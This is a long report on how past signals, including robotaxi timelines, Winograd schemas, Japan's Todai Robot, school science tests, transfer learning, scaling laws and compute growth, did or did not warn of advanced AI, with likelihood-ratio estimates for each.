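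Tesla is well behind Waymo but growing. At the start of September 2026, it announced that its robotaxis had driven a million miles without a human supervisor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In one October week it drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, Texas, although Waymo still drove seven times as far nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving, so it isn't comparable with the September figure (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla now has robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals in Austin and Dallas, which is close to what Ford promised for 2021.

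China's largest operator, the technology company Baidu, was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo had been giving that spring. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets in China. Companies in two countries reached a similar point at about the same time, which suggests that the delay did not result from one firm's mistakes or one government's rules.

### Technology, law and money

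Law did hold some companies back. California required a trained driver behind the wheel of every test car until 2018. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) noted that federal vehicle safety standards still did not address automated driving systems. Those standards were written for cars with drivers, so Ford's design without a steering wheel would have needed special permission.

Arizona had allowed driverless cars with very few rules since 2015, and ordinary cars fitted with sensors already met the federal standards. If law had been the main obstacle, robotaxis should have become common in Phoenix within a year or two. At the end of 2019, it had only Waymo's small service in Chandler, which supervised every ride remotely.

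Money explains which companies gave up better than it explains why self-driving cars were delayed. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 after deciding that a profitable service was too far off. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Both would probably have continued if the cars had been close to working well at a reasonable price. The business needs expensive sensors, detailed maps and remote staff largely because the software can't yet work without them.

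At Cruise, a technical failure also led to a legal problem and then a financial one. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The software had mishandled a very unusual situation. California suspended the company's permits, partly because officials thought it had withheld video of the dragging, and Cruise stopped driverless rides across the country. The technical problem was probably the largest cause of the delay overall, since it did the most to create the legal and financial problems.

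### Did the delay show that AI was slow?

By about 2020 many people thought the slow progress of self-driving cars pointed to a wider problem with AI. Some of the best-funded AI teams had worked on one task for a decade, with huge amounts of data, and had missed nearly every target date. It was reasonable to suspect that neural networks did well on familiar material and badly on anything new, and that this would limit them everywhere. Brooks held a similar view. In January 2020 he called the results of all the computing that AI researchers had used since 2012 "not very impressive" compared with a human brain, and worried that the deep learning and self-driving car bubbles would both burst. He had also predicted that the popular press would start declaring the era of deep learning over by 2020.

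OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 five months later. Brooks had predicted the progress of self-driving cars far better than the car makers, but he was badly wrong about the future of deep learning. He came closer with a related prediction in 2018, that a conversational program able to keep track of long-term context would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2023. That date was only slightly too late.

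The other explanation for the delay is that a self-driving car has to make very few errors. A chatbot that gets one question in twenty wrong is still useful, because the user can check the answer or ask again, but a car that makes a dangerous mistake at even one junction in ten thousand is not. The same rate of improvement can therefore produce a popular chatbot years before it produces a car that people would trust to drive unsupervised. On this account, the delay showed how much reliability driving requires, but was only weak evidence of how fast AI was improving.

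Events since 2020 mostly support this explanation. If AI as a whole had been progressing slowly, language models should have been late too, but they improved faster than most people expected. In November 2026, a general-purpose model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and in the same month California took Waymo's cars off the freeways. A model can fail at a proof any number of times as long as one attempt passes the check, but a car has to handle each construction zone correctly on the first attempt.

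Error tolerance is only part of the explanation. The sceptics were right that the networks of the 2010s coped badly with unfamiliar situations, including in image recognition. A car with a better general understanding of the world would need fewer examples of every odd event. Driving software also has to react within a fraction of a second, on a computer that fits in the car, and software that acts in the physical world has generally lagged behind software that handles text. The sceptics' mistake was to assume that the limits on one hard physical task would apply to all other tasks.

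### What driverless cars were worth as a sign

Five of the six forecasts in the companies' timetable failed outright, and the sixth is right only on a generous reading. The experts whom the White House officials cited did better by giving no date. They agreed that automated cars would eventually be safer than human drivers, which now appears to be true on city streets. Brooks was more accurate than the companies on dates up to 2025, but he underestimated how good one service would become.

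Little self-driving technology carried over to general-purpose AI models. The robotaxis of the 2010s relied on laser sensors, detailed maps, and separate programs for recognizing objects, predicting movements and planning a route. More has since moved from general-purpose models to cars. In 2024, for example, Waymo researchers published an experimental driving system built on Google's language model Gemini. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes how Tesla and the British company Wayve are betting on *end-to-end learning*, in which a single network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Paxton thinks this may let them expand to new cities faster than Waymo, and mentions that Wayve once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. If this approach works, progress in general AI will have been a more informative sign of progress in self-driving cars than the reverse.

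The demonstrations of 2014 to 2017 had almost no warning value. A good test ride was likely whether or not advanced AI was near, so its likelihood ratio was barely above 1. The delay in deploying driverless cars is more interesting because it changed people's minds. Suppose driverless cars had a 90% chance of still being rare in 2020 if advanced AI was far off, and a 70% chance if it was fairly near, given how reliable a car has to be. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.8, so someone who put the probability of advanced AI being near at 25% should have lowered it to about 21%. Even that small change was in the wrong direction, because general-purpose models arrived while driverless cars were still rare. The delay was therefore a misleading sign, most of all for people who took the scarcity of driverless cars in 2020 as proof that AI had stalled.

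## Language tests thought to need common sense

A driver who sees a ball roll into the road knows that a child may be running after it. Researchers call this kind of everyday knowledge *common sense*. Many thought computers would need it for language too, because people leave out most of what their listeners already know. In the 2010s, several groups built language tests that seemed impossible to pass without common sense. Programs did badly on them until about 2017, then improved very quickly.

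### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the best-known test in 2011. It uses pairs of sentences like this one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second it means the suitcase. Most readers know this at once and don't notice that the pronoun could refer to either. Levesque called such a pair a *Winograd schema*, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Winograd's 1972 thesis had a pair about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit, in one version because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated it.

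In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explain why they thought statistical tricks would fail. A program sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule like "pick the first thing mentioned" gives the same answer to both versions, so it is right half the time, no better than guessing. The only useful clue is the word that changes, and using it seems to require knowing something about trophies and suitcases.

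They also rejected pairs that a program could solve with simple word associations. To work out who "they" are when women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, a program needs to know only that "pregnant" appears near "women" more often than near "pills". They called the remaining test "Google-proof", and thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical patterns could resolve Winograd's example about the councillors.

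### From 58% to 90%

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs entered the only Winograd contest, held in 2016. The qualifying round had 60 pronoun problems, taken from existing texts because good schemas are hard to write. The best program got 58% right, so nobody won a prize and the organizers never held the second round, which would have used real schemas. Most entrants had given their programs hand-written facts about the world, but only those the published examples required.

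In a later experiment, one researcher wrote a logical reasoning program that solved 84% of the schemas when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the relevant background facts. When software did the translating, the same program solved fewer than half. The program could handle the reasoning, but nobody knew how to give it enough knowledge.

Language models get their knowledge from text. A model trained to predict text can estimate how probable any sentence is, so a program can replace the pronoun with each candidate and compare the results:

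P(… because the trophy is too big) versus P(… because the suitcase is too big)

The program picks whichever is more probable, and nobody has to write down facts about luggage. Scores on the standard set of 273 sentences rose quickly once researchers started using such models.

| Date | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Early language models from Google | 63.7% |
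| February 2019 | GPT-2, from OpenAI | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a Google model, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a Facebook model, with extra training on similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, from OpenAI, without extra training | 88.3% |

In one study, people scored about 92% on 143 of these sentences, so the best program roughly matched them by the end of 2019.

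### The least impressive feat

In 2017 Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named a robot unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that programs were scoring 50 to 60% on Winograd schemas, and was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years, whatever methods people used.

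A few months after the panel, Yudkowsky heard about a breakthrough on the schemas and suggested that the forecaster might be getting nervous. He cited a paper reporting scores of up to 70%. It probably described a neural network from early 2017 that Kocijan and colleagues also list at 70%. But they mark that score as coming from a modified version of the test, which usually means a hand-picked part of it. A related program by the researchers who built the network got only 53% on the full set.

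The forecast was right. Yudkowsky did not date the panel, but he wrote in October 2017 that about a year remained, which puts the deadline between late 2018 and early 2019. During that period, the best score on the standard set was between 64% and 71%. In June 2019 a program reached 89% on a closely related set of Winograd problems, and RoBERTa passed 90% on the standard set that November.

A panellist who was 90% sure that there would be no success within two years would have earned an excellent Brier score of 0.01. With a deadline one year later, the same forecast would have scored 0.81. The panellist knew the subject well enough to rule out a success within two years, but anyone who took the answer to mean that the problem would last a long time would soon have been proved wrong.

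### A robot applies to the University of Tokyo

In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics started building Todai Robot, a program meant to pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo (Todai), the country's most selective university. The institute wanted the program to do well on the national admissions test by 2016 and pass Todai's own exam by 2021.

In November 2016 the team stopped trying to get its program into Todai. According to Business Standard's *Japanese robot flunks top university entry exam*, the program scored 525 out of 950 (55%) on a mock version of the national test, only 14 points more than the year before, while applicants to Todai reportedly need about 80%. Its deviation score was 57.1, on a scale where the average is 50 and each 10 points is one standard deviation, so it did better than about three-quarters of the students. Noriko Arai, who led the project,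 later said the program could have got into 70% of Japan's universities, according to ACM, a professional society for computer scientists.

The program struggled with reading. The Japan Times (2016) quotes Arai as saying that AI did badly on questions that need "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The program was strongest in mathematics. Fujitsu (2016), one of the partners, announced the same month that it had a deviation score of 76.2 in mathematics on a mock Todai exam. That score would put it in the top 1% of test takers.

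Researchers kept working on the English paper for another three years. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* describes a program that scored 185 out of 200 on the 2019 national test. The program was built around XLNet, a language model pretrained on a huge amount of general text, and the team added methods for particular kinds of question. For example, it used a dictionary for questions about pronunciation. To train it to spot a sentence that didn't belong in a paragraph, the team made practice questions by shuffling the sentences of ordinary texts, which raised its score on such questions from 6 to 15 out of 15. Without these additions the program would have scored 154, so most of its marks came from standard methods that anyone could have used.

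General-purpose models then passed the exam that Todai Robot was built for. Each year, the Tokyo company LifePrompt gives OpenAI's latest model the real exam and has teachers from a large cram school mark the written answers. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reports that GPT-4 fell short of the minimum passing score in 2024 and that o1 passed in 2025, about four years later than the Todai Robot project had originally planned.

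In 2026 ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking outscored every human applicant on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. It got 503 out of 550 on the science exam, where the best applicant got 453, and 452 on the humanities exam, where the best got 434. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT's mark in science mathematics rose from 38 out of 120 to a perfect 120 in one year.

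Todai Robot was good at mathematics and bad at reading, while the language models learned to read first and caught up in mathematics later. The same pattern appeared in November 2026, when a reporter gave South Korea's college entrance questions to several chatbots. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports that the free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 English reading questions correctly but only 32 of 46 in mathematics. A paid model, Claude Opus 5.5, got all 74 right. The settings differed between chatbots, so this isn't a proper ranking.

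Arai's diagnosis was partly right, because the 2026 model still got only 25% on essay questions in subjects like world history. On the multiple-choice national test, its worst subject was Japanese, at 90%, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. But Todai Robot's failure in 2016 did not mean that machines had reached a limit in reading, as became clear within three years.

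### School science

The Allen Institute for AI, a research organization in Seattle, chose science exams for American schoolchildren as its test. One question asks which property of a mineral a person can tell just by looking: luster, mass, weight or hardness. A student needs a little science and some ordinary experience of looking at things to answer it.

The institute ran a public contest, which ended in February 2016, on questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. Hundreds of teams entered, and the best program answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The leading teams mostly searched large collections of text for passages that matched a question and one of its answers.

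In 2018 the institute published a harder set of school questions called the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Researchers kept only questions that a search program and a program based on word associations both got wrong. The first neural networks they tried did no better than guessing.

By September 2019 the institute's program, Aristo, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York State exam for the same age group, and more than 80% on the exam for students about to leave school. Aristo combined several methods, but most of its improvement came from BERT and RoBERTa. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 96.3% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. These questions are now too easy to be much use for comparing leading models.

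### When did speech and translation reach human parity?

Two other language abilities seemed to arrive earlier. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its software could transcribe telephone conversations as accurately as professionals. Researchers measure this with the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / (words actually spoken)

Microsoft's program and the professional transcribers the company hired both had an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of calls between strangers, recorded around 1990. But as with ImageNet, the human error rate depended on who did the work and how carefully. In 2017 IBM had people transcribe the same calls with more checking, and their error rate was 5.1%. On a second set, of calls between friends and relatives, the human error rate was 11.3% in Microsoft's study and 6.8% in IBM's. IBM's own program had an error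 rate of 10.3% on that set, which was better than the human rate in Microsoft's study but much worse than the one in IBM's.

Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of 2017. He meant that programs would beat the average person on most recognized benchmarks, for example seven out of ten that experts might suggest. When he reviewed the forecast, he did not ask experts for such a list. He marked it false because programs still had trouble with noise, accents and several people talking at once, and because no leading laboratory claimed to have solved the problem. This standard was stricter than the one he had written down, though probably a fairer reading of "solved". The miss added 0.36 to the total he used to calculate his average Brier score.

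Brundage also made a better guess in his review. Speech researchers were still training on roughly 20,000 hours of recordings, and he suspected that a few hundred thousand hours might make a large difference. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours. It performed much better on unfamiliar recordings than earlier models that did equally well on a standard benchmark. In speech too, the effect of more data was therefore a much more informative sign than headlines about human parity.

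In September 2016, Google announced a neural network for translation that made about 60% fewer errors than its old system on several major language pairs. For some pairs, human raters scored its output nearly as highly as a person's translation. Google described this as narrowing the gap with human translation. Microsoft explicitly claimed parity in March 2018, saying that its translations of Chinese news into English were as good as professional ones.

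Microsoft's raters had judged one sentence at a time. Later that year, researchers in Zurich and Edinburgh showed professional translators the same material as whole articles, and the translators clearly preferred the human versions. A sentence can be translated well on its own and still call someone by a different name than the previous sentence did. The parity claim was true of isolated sentences, but people who heard it naturally took it to apply to whole documents.

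### Flaws in the tests

Kocijan and colleagues think that a program can match people on Winograd schemas without having common sense, even though two of them, Davis and Morgenstern, helped to create the challenge. In their view, the schemas were easy for people to answer and easy to grade, but were not an adequate test of common sense.

One reason is that some of the sentences could be solved by word association, which the rules were supposed to exclude. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. "Repaired" goes with "roof" much more often than with "tree". Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273.

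That flaw can't explain much of the result. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would be expected to score

(37 + 118) / 273 = 57%

RoBERTa scored 90%, so it must also have done well on sentences without an obvious giveaway.

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues made a more serious case. They argued that subtler patterns remained in the data, that very large training sets may have contained the answers or the knowledge needed to find them, and that the scoring was too lenient. A program that understands the trophy sentence should get both versions right, but the usual scoring gives credit for getting only one right. When they scored the versions in pairs and corrected for the other problems, the scores of the models they examined dropped sharply. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) takes the similar view that programs could exploit weaknesses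 in the test without humanlike intelligence.

Researchers tried to repair the test by collecting about 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande, and filtering out many that a simple program could answer from surface patterns. Within about two years, a model scored 91%, close to the human score of 94%. Kocijan and colleagues found many flawed sentences in this set too, and noted that models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the correct explanation for it.

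Several people had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the test's creators that it would attract people with no interest in understanding language, who would use "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" on one narrow kind of problem. Another researcher, Eduard Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT program in the table.

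### One method, many tests

Hofstadter correctly warned that a machine could pass these tests without understanding language as people do. He expected it to rely on narrow tricks, but the method that worked was the most general one anyone had tried.

Aristo's result came out in September 2019, and RoBERTa's Winograd score and the score of 185 in English followed in November. Three groups on two continents had been working on different tests with elaborate methods of their own, in some cases for most of a decade. All three succeeded within about three months of each other, using language models pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words.

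It would be an odd coincidence if each program had passed only because of a flaw in its own test, since a badly written sentence about a roof in one test doesn't help a program answer a question about minerals in another. Flaws that the tests shared could explain some of the results, because most of the questions were multiple choice and all of them covered things that people often write about. The programs also needed extra training for each test, and RoBERTa could not have held a conversation about the topics it was tested on.

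GPT-3's result is harder to dismiss. It scored 88.3% on the schemas in 2020 with no extra training on pronouns, and the same model could translate, answer trivia questions and write passable news stories. OpenAI checked whether the model had already seen the answers and found that about 45% of the Winograd sentences overlapped with its training text, but its score was only 2.6% lower on the rest. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the criticisms by Elazar's group do not cover models like GPT-3.

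If the models had merely exploited bad tests, they should have kept failing less artificial ones. Kocijan and colleagues recommended such tests, with long documents and answers in the program's own words, and wrote that success on the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" on the larger problem. The Todai exam is a reasonable example of such a test, and general-purpose models built on text prediction went from failing it to earning the top mark between 2024 and 2026. Success on the schemas therefore came before success on at least much of the larger problem.

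This doesn't show that today's models have common sense as Levesque meant it. Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that a high exam score is as natural for AI as fast arithmetic is for a calculator. The comparison is a little unfair, because a calculator can't write an essay. But a person watching for advanced AI only had to notice that researchers no longer needed a separate method for each test, and could do that without deciding what the programs understood.

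### A warning that came in 2019

Forecasters had a mixed record on timing. Yudkowsky's panellist was right about the schemas, and Brundage was too optimistic about speech. The Todai team's original target was about four years too early, but much closer than it seemed when the team gave up.

Today's chatbots use nearly all of the method that succeeded on the Winograd, science and English tests. The models that passed those tests were closely related to the ones behind the chatbots and used a network design from translation research. The hand-written facts and logical rules used in 2016 mostly disappeared.

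The low scores of 2016 had little value as a warning, and the slight evidence they gave pointed the wrong way. Programs were likely to do badly then whether advanced AI was ten years off or fifty, so a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 seems right. That would have lowered a 25% probability that advanced AI was near to 23%. The claims of human parity in speech and translation justified a ratio barely above 1.

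The successes of 2019 were much stronger evidence. Given the doubts about the tests, any one of them might have justified a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Treating the three as independent would give a combined ratio of about 3.4, but the tests shared a format and some weaknesses, so 2.5 is more reasonable. That would have raised the probability that advanced AI was fairly near from 25% to about 45%, three years before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who had written in 2016 that these tests needed common sense had good reason to be impressed when programs passed them, but many of the people best placed to notice were explaining why the tests had been flawed.

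## Transfer learning and the gains from scale

The language models that passed those tests in 2019 came out of several years of research that few people outside the field had followed. But some AI researchers had described the pattern to look for. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council held workshops and meetings where it asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching, and it published three kinds of answer that October.

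| What would show general AI approaching | The council's example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | A robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning | General-purpose models arrived first |
| One method replacing several | A single method for applications that used to need different ones | Happened, mostly between 2018 and 2022 |
| Solving a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning | A model that learns English-to-Spanish translation, then quickly picks up Chinese-to-French or Russian poetry | Happened, starting in 2018 |

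A system that succeeds at a wide range of loosely structured tasks is more or less a general-purpose model by definition, so this sign could hardly appear much before the outcome. The robot was also a poor example, because no robot could do anything like a full round of household chores when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and anyone waiting for one would have had no warning of ChatGPT.

The other two answers closely match how AI later developed. In 2016 researchers used different kinds of neural network to translate text, recognize images and transcribe speech. Transformers now do all three, and one general-purpose model can translate Chinese into French and write a Russian poem without separate training for either task.

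But neither answer included a date or a threshold. Researchers were already adapting networks trained on ImageNet to other visual tasks, so someone could have argued in 2016 that transfer learning had arrived. The officials also thought AGI was decades away, so they did not expect to need the list soon.

### Pretraining on ordinary text

ImageNet worked for pretraining because people had labeled more than a million photographs. For most language tasks, researchers had only a few thousand labeled examples, but they had almost unlimited ordinary text. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Google researchers Dai and Le looked for a way to use that text.

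A network first learned either to predict the next word in a text or to read a whole passage and then reproduce it from memory. The same network was then trained on a small labeled set, such as movie reviews marked as positive or negative. Each figure in the table is the percentage of test examples that the network got wrong.

| Task | No pretraining | Predicting the next word | Reproducing the passage | Best earlier result |
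|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging long movie reviews | 13.5% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Judging single sentences from reviews | 20.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| Sorting messages by topic | 18.0% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 17.1% |

Today's language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, so the results for next-word prediction are the interesting ones now. In 2015 it looked like the weaker training exercise. It made the network slightly worse at judging single sentences, and Dai and Le suspected that it trained a network to look only a few words ahead.

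Two of their other findings were more encouraging. First training the network to reproduce 7.9 million Amazon movie reviews cut its error on single sentences from 20.3% to 16.7%, so unlabeled text could partly make up for a shortage of labels. They also noted that different methods had set the earlier records, while theirs did well on every task they tried. This matches the "one method replacing several" sign, which the council published a year later.

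Other researchers took up next-word prediction within months. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) reports that pretraining with it was very effective on every data set tested.

### Translating between languages without examples

A month after the council published its translation example, Google announced something close to it. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network on several language pairs at once. They added a marker at the start of each input sentence to specify the target language, and otherwise left the network's design unchanged.

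One such network learned to translate between English and Portuguese and between English and Spanish. The researchers then had it translate Portuguese into Spanish, a pair missing from its training data. They graded the results with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Method for Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Multilingual network with no Portuguese–Spanish examples | 24.75 |
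| Translating into English first, then into Spanish | 30.91 |
| Network trained only on Portuguese–Spanish examples | 31.50 |
| Multilingual network with a few Portuguese–Spanish examples added | 31.77 |

The bottom row is the best evidence of transfer. After learning the English pairs, the network needed about a tenth as many Portuguese–Spanish examples to match a network trained on that pair alone. The council had described this kind of faster learning.

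But Portuguese and Spanish are very similar. Translating from Spanish to Japanese without examples of that pair scored 9.14, about half the 18.00 that the same network scored by translating through English. The method also could not handle a language that was missing from the training data.

Johnson and colleagues also taught one network 12 language pairs. On average it translated 5.6% worse than 12 separate networks, but a larger version, still less than a quarter of the size of the 12 networks combined, was only 2.5% worse. A bigger network could therefore combine many skills with less loss of performance in each.

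### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI returned to predicting text, this time with far more text. For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took about a month on four graphics chips.

Although the network was trained without labels showing which reviews were favorable, one of its 4,096 units came to track whether the text so far was positive or negative. A classifier using only that unit labeled movie reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096. Fixing the unit at a positive value made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at a negative value made it write mostly negative ones.

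Radford and colleagues thought the unit might have appeared because a reviewer's mood helps predict what comes next. If so, a network might also learn anything else that helps predict text, including grammar, facts and the steps of an argument. This is now one of the standard explanations for why text prediction produces broad abilities, but in 2017 the evidence for it was a single unit in a network trained only on product reviews.

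The network also had limits. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, extra labeled examples barely helped after the first ten or so, and the network scored slightly below a simple program that counted common phrases. It was also poor at judging whether two image captions had similar meanings. Radford and colleagues blamed the narrow range of training text and recommended larger networks and a wider mix of sources.

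### The transformer

The networks in all of these experiments read text in order, and each step could start only after the previous one finished. This made training slow, because graphics chips save time only when they can do many calculations at once. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) introduced the transformer to remove this constraint.

A transformer relies on *attention*, which lets every word in a passage draw information directly from the others. The network converts each word into three lists of numbers. The query represents the information that would help to interpret the word, the key represents the kind of information the word can supply, and the value is the information itself. The network then calculates

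attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for all the words. QKᵀ gives a score for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from getting too large. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses the weights to average the values. If the query for "it" closely matches the key for "trophy", the new representation of "it" consists largely of information about the trophy.

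During training, the transformer can process all the words at once. It scored 28.4 on BLEU in English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier system, with less than a third of that system's training compute.

Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer as an advance in translation, but their paper included hints of wider use. With almost no adjustment, the transformer came close to the best specialized programs at working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. Two parts of one network seemed to have learned to work out what the word "its" refers to, a skill that Winograd schemas test. The researchers also planned to try the design on images, audio and video. Many papers end with plans like that, so a reader in 2017 had little reason to take these more seriously.

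### Error falls predictably with more data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, asked how much networks improve when they get more data. The researchers worked at Baidu, and their experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time. They trained networks on larger and larger samples, making the networks bigger as the samples grew. In translation, word prediction, image recognition and speech recognition, the error followed a *power law*:

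error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. For word prediction β was −0.0656, so with ten times as much data the error is multiplied by

10^(−0.0656) ≈ 0.86

and falls by about 14%. The same calculation for the other tasks gives much bigger gains, though each task has its own measure of error.

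| Task | β | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Image recognition, one guess | −0.309 | 51% |

Better network designs lowered the error but left the exponent β about the same. With a power law, researchers could train a few small networks, fit a line to the results and estimate what a much larger project would achieve before paying for it. Earlier that year, Sun and colleagues had found steady gains from more image data, but the Baidu result covered four fields.

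In 2017, Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to get much better. Halving the error in word prediction would take nearly 40,000 times as much data. Their largest sample had a few hundred million words, so that would require more than ten trillion. This must have looked absurd at the time, but in 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and word fragments.

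The formula predicts how well a network guesses the next word, but nobody knew how accurate its guesses had to be before it could pass an exam or write a program. Even the basic measurements took time to catch on. As late as September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) noted that nobody had produced a formula for how much the error changes as models grow.

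### A forecast that missed by a few months

In January 2017 Brundage gave a 70% chance that "something really impressive" would happen in transfer learning by the end of the year. Any one of these would have qualified: a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a keynote talk at a leading conference, widespread coverage in the technology press, or the agreement of seven out of ten experts.

When the year was over, Brundage asked Sebastian Ruder, a specialist in transfer learning. Ruder thought there had been significant progress, but doubted that experts would agree on any particular achievement. Brundage marked the forecast as false. The sentiment neuron and the transformer had both come out that year, but even a well-informed person looking for advances in transfer learning did not recognize them as such.

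This is partly because Brundage expected the breakthrough elsewhere. He thought it might involve game-playing programs, and gave a 60% chance that it would use one of two recent techniques for teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones. Researchers cited both techniques in later work, but neither led to a major result that year.

Ruder helped produce the missing achievement. Two weeks after Brundage published his review, he and Jeremy Howard released ULMFiT, which pretrained a network on Wikipedia and adapted it to six text-classification tasks. With 100 labeled examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. In June 2018 OpenAI released the first GPT, a transformer pretrained on thousands of books that beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tests. Google's BERT set records on 11 language tasks that October.

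Brundage's forecast would very probably have come true with a deadline one year later, and it would then have added 0.09 rather than 0.49 to the total behind his Brier score. Transfer learning was fashionable, but as he noted afterwards, researchers are also drawn to problems because they are hard and interesting, so a topic's popularity is a poor reason to expect progress within a year. Transfer learning did turn out to matter, though later than its popularity had suggested.

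### The growth in training compute

Bigger networks and more data require more computing, and the amount that researchers used was growing much faster than most people realized. In May 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* compared the training compute of well-known systems since 2012. AlphaGo Zero had used about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, which means that compute had doubled every 3.4 months:

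300,000 ≈ 2^18.2, and 18.2 doublings × 3.4 months ≈ 62 months

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute. Doubling every 18 months, the usual rate for computer chips, would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period. Later estimates based on more systems put the doubling time at about six months, still much shorter than 18 months.

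OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest projects still used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware, so the trend had plenty of room to continue if somebody had a reason to pay for it.

The trend therefore dates from 2012 to 2017, but most people couldn't have recognized it as a sign until someone had worked out the figures. It was also easy to misread, because anyone who judged 2017 research by how much compute it used would have overlooked the transformer. The system on the chart that used the most compute was a Go program. The transformer was in an appendix, in a list of results that used "modest" amounts of compute, and OpenAI estimated that it took roughly 900 times less than Google's previous translation system.

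### Who expected it at the time

The clearest dated record is an email Ilya Sutskever wrote on July 12, 2017. He said that OpenAI would need to "exponentially increase our hardware spend" each year, and that there was reason to believe AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. OpenAI published the email years later, during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, and chose which emails to release. The email is still better evidence than anyone's memory because it was written at the time.

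Sutskever correctly predicted, five months before the Baidu paper, that spending would have to grow exponentially. His total was too low, since the leading companies have now spent far more than $10 billion and people still argue about whether AGI has arrived. His reasons may have had little to do with text. He had worked on the sentiment neuron that spring, but OpenAI links the growing need for computing to its program for the game Dota 2.

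OpenAI later wrote that it had realized in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. This account is consistent with the email but less trustworthy, because the company wrote it to explain why it had needed to raise money as a business.

In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, said he had written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, while working at OpenAI. By his account, he argued in it that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and a goal that a network can keep getting better at.

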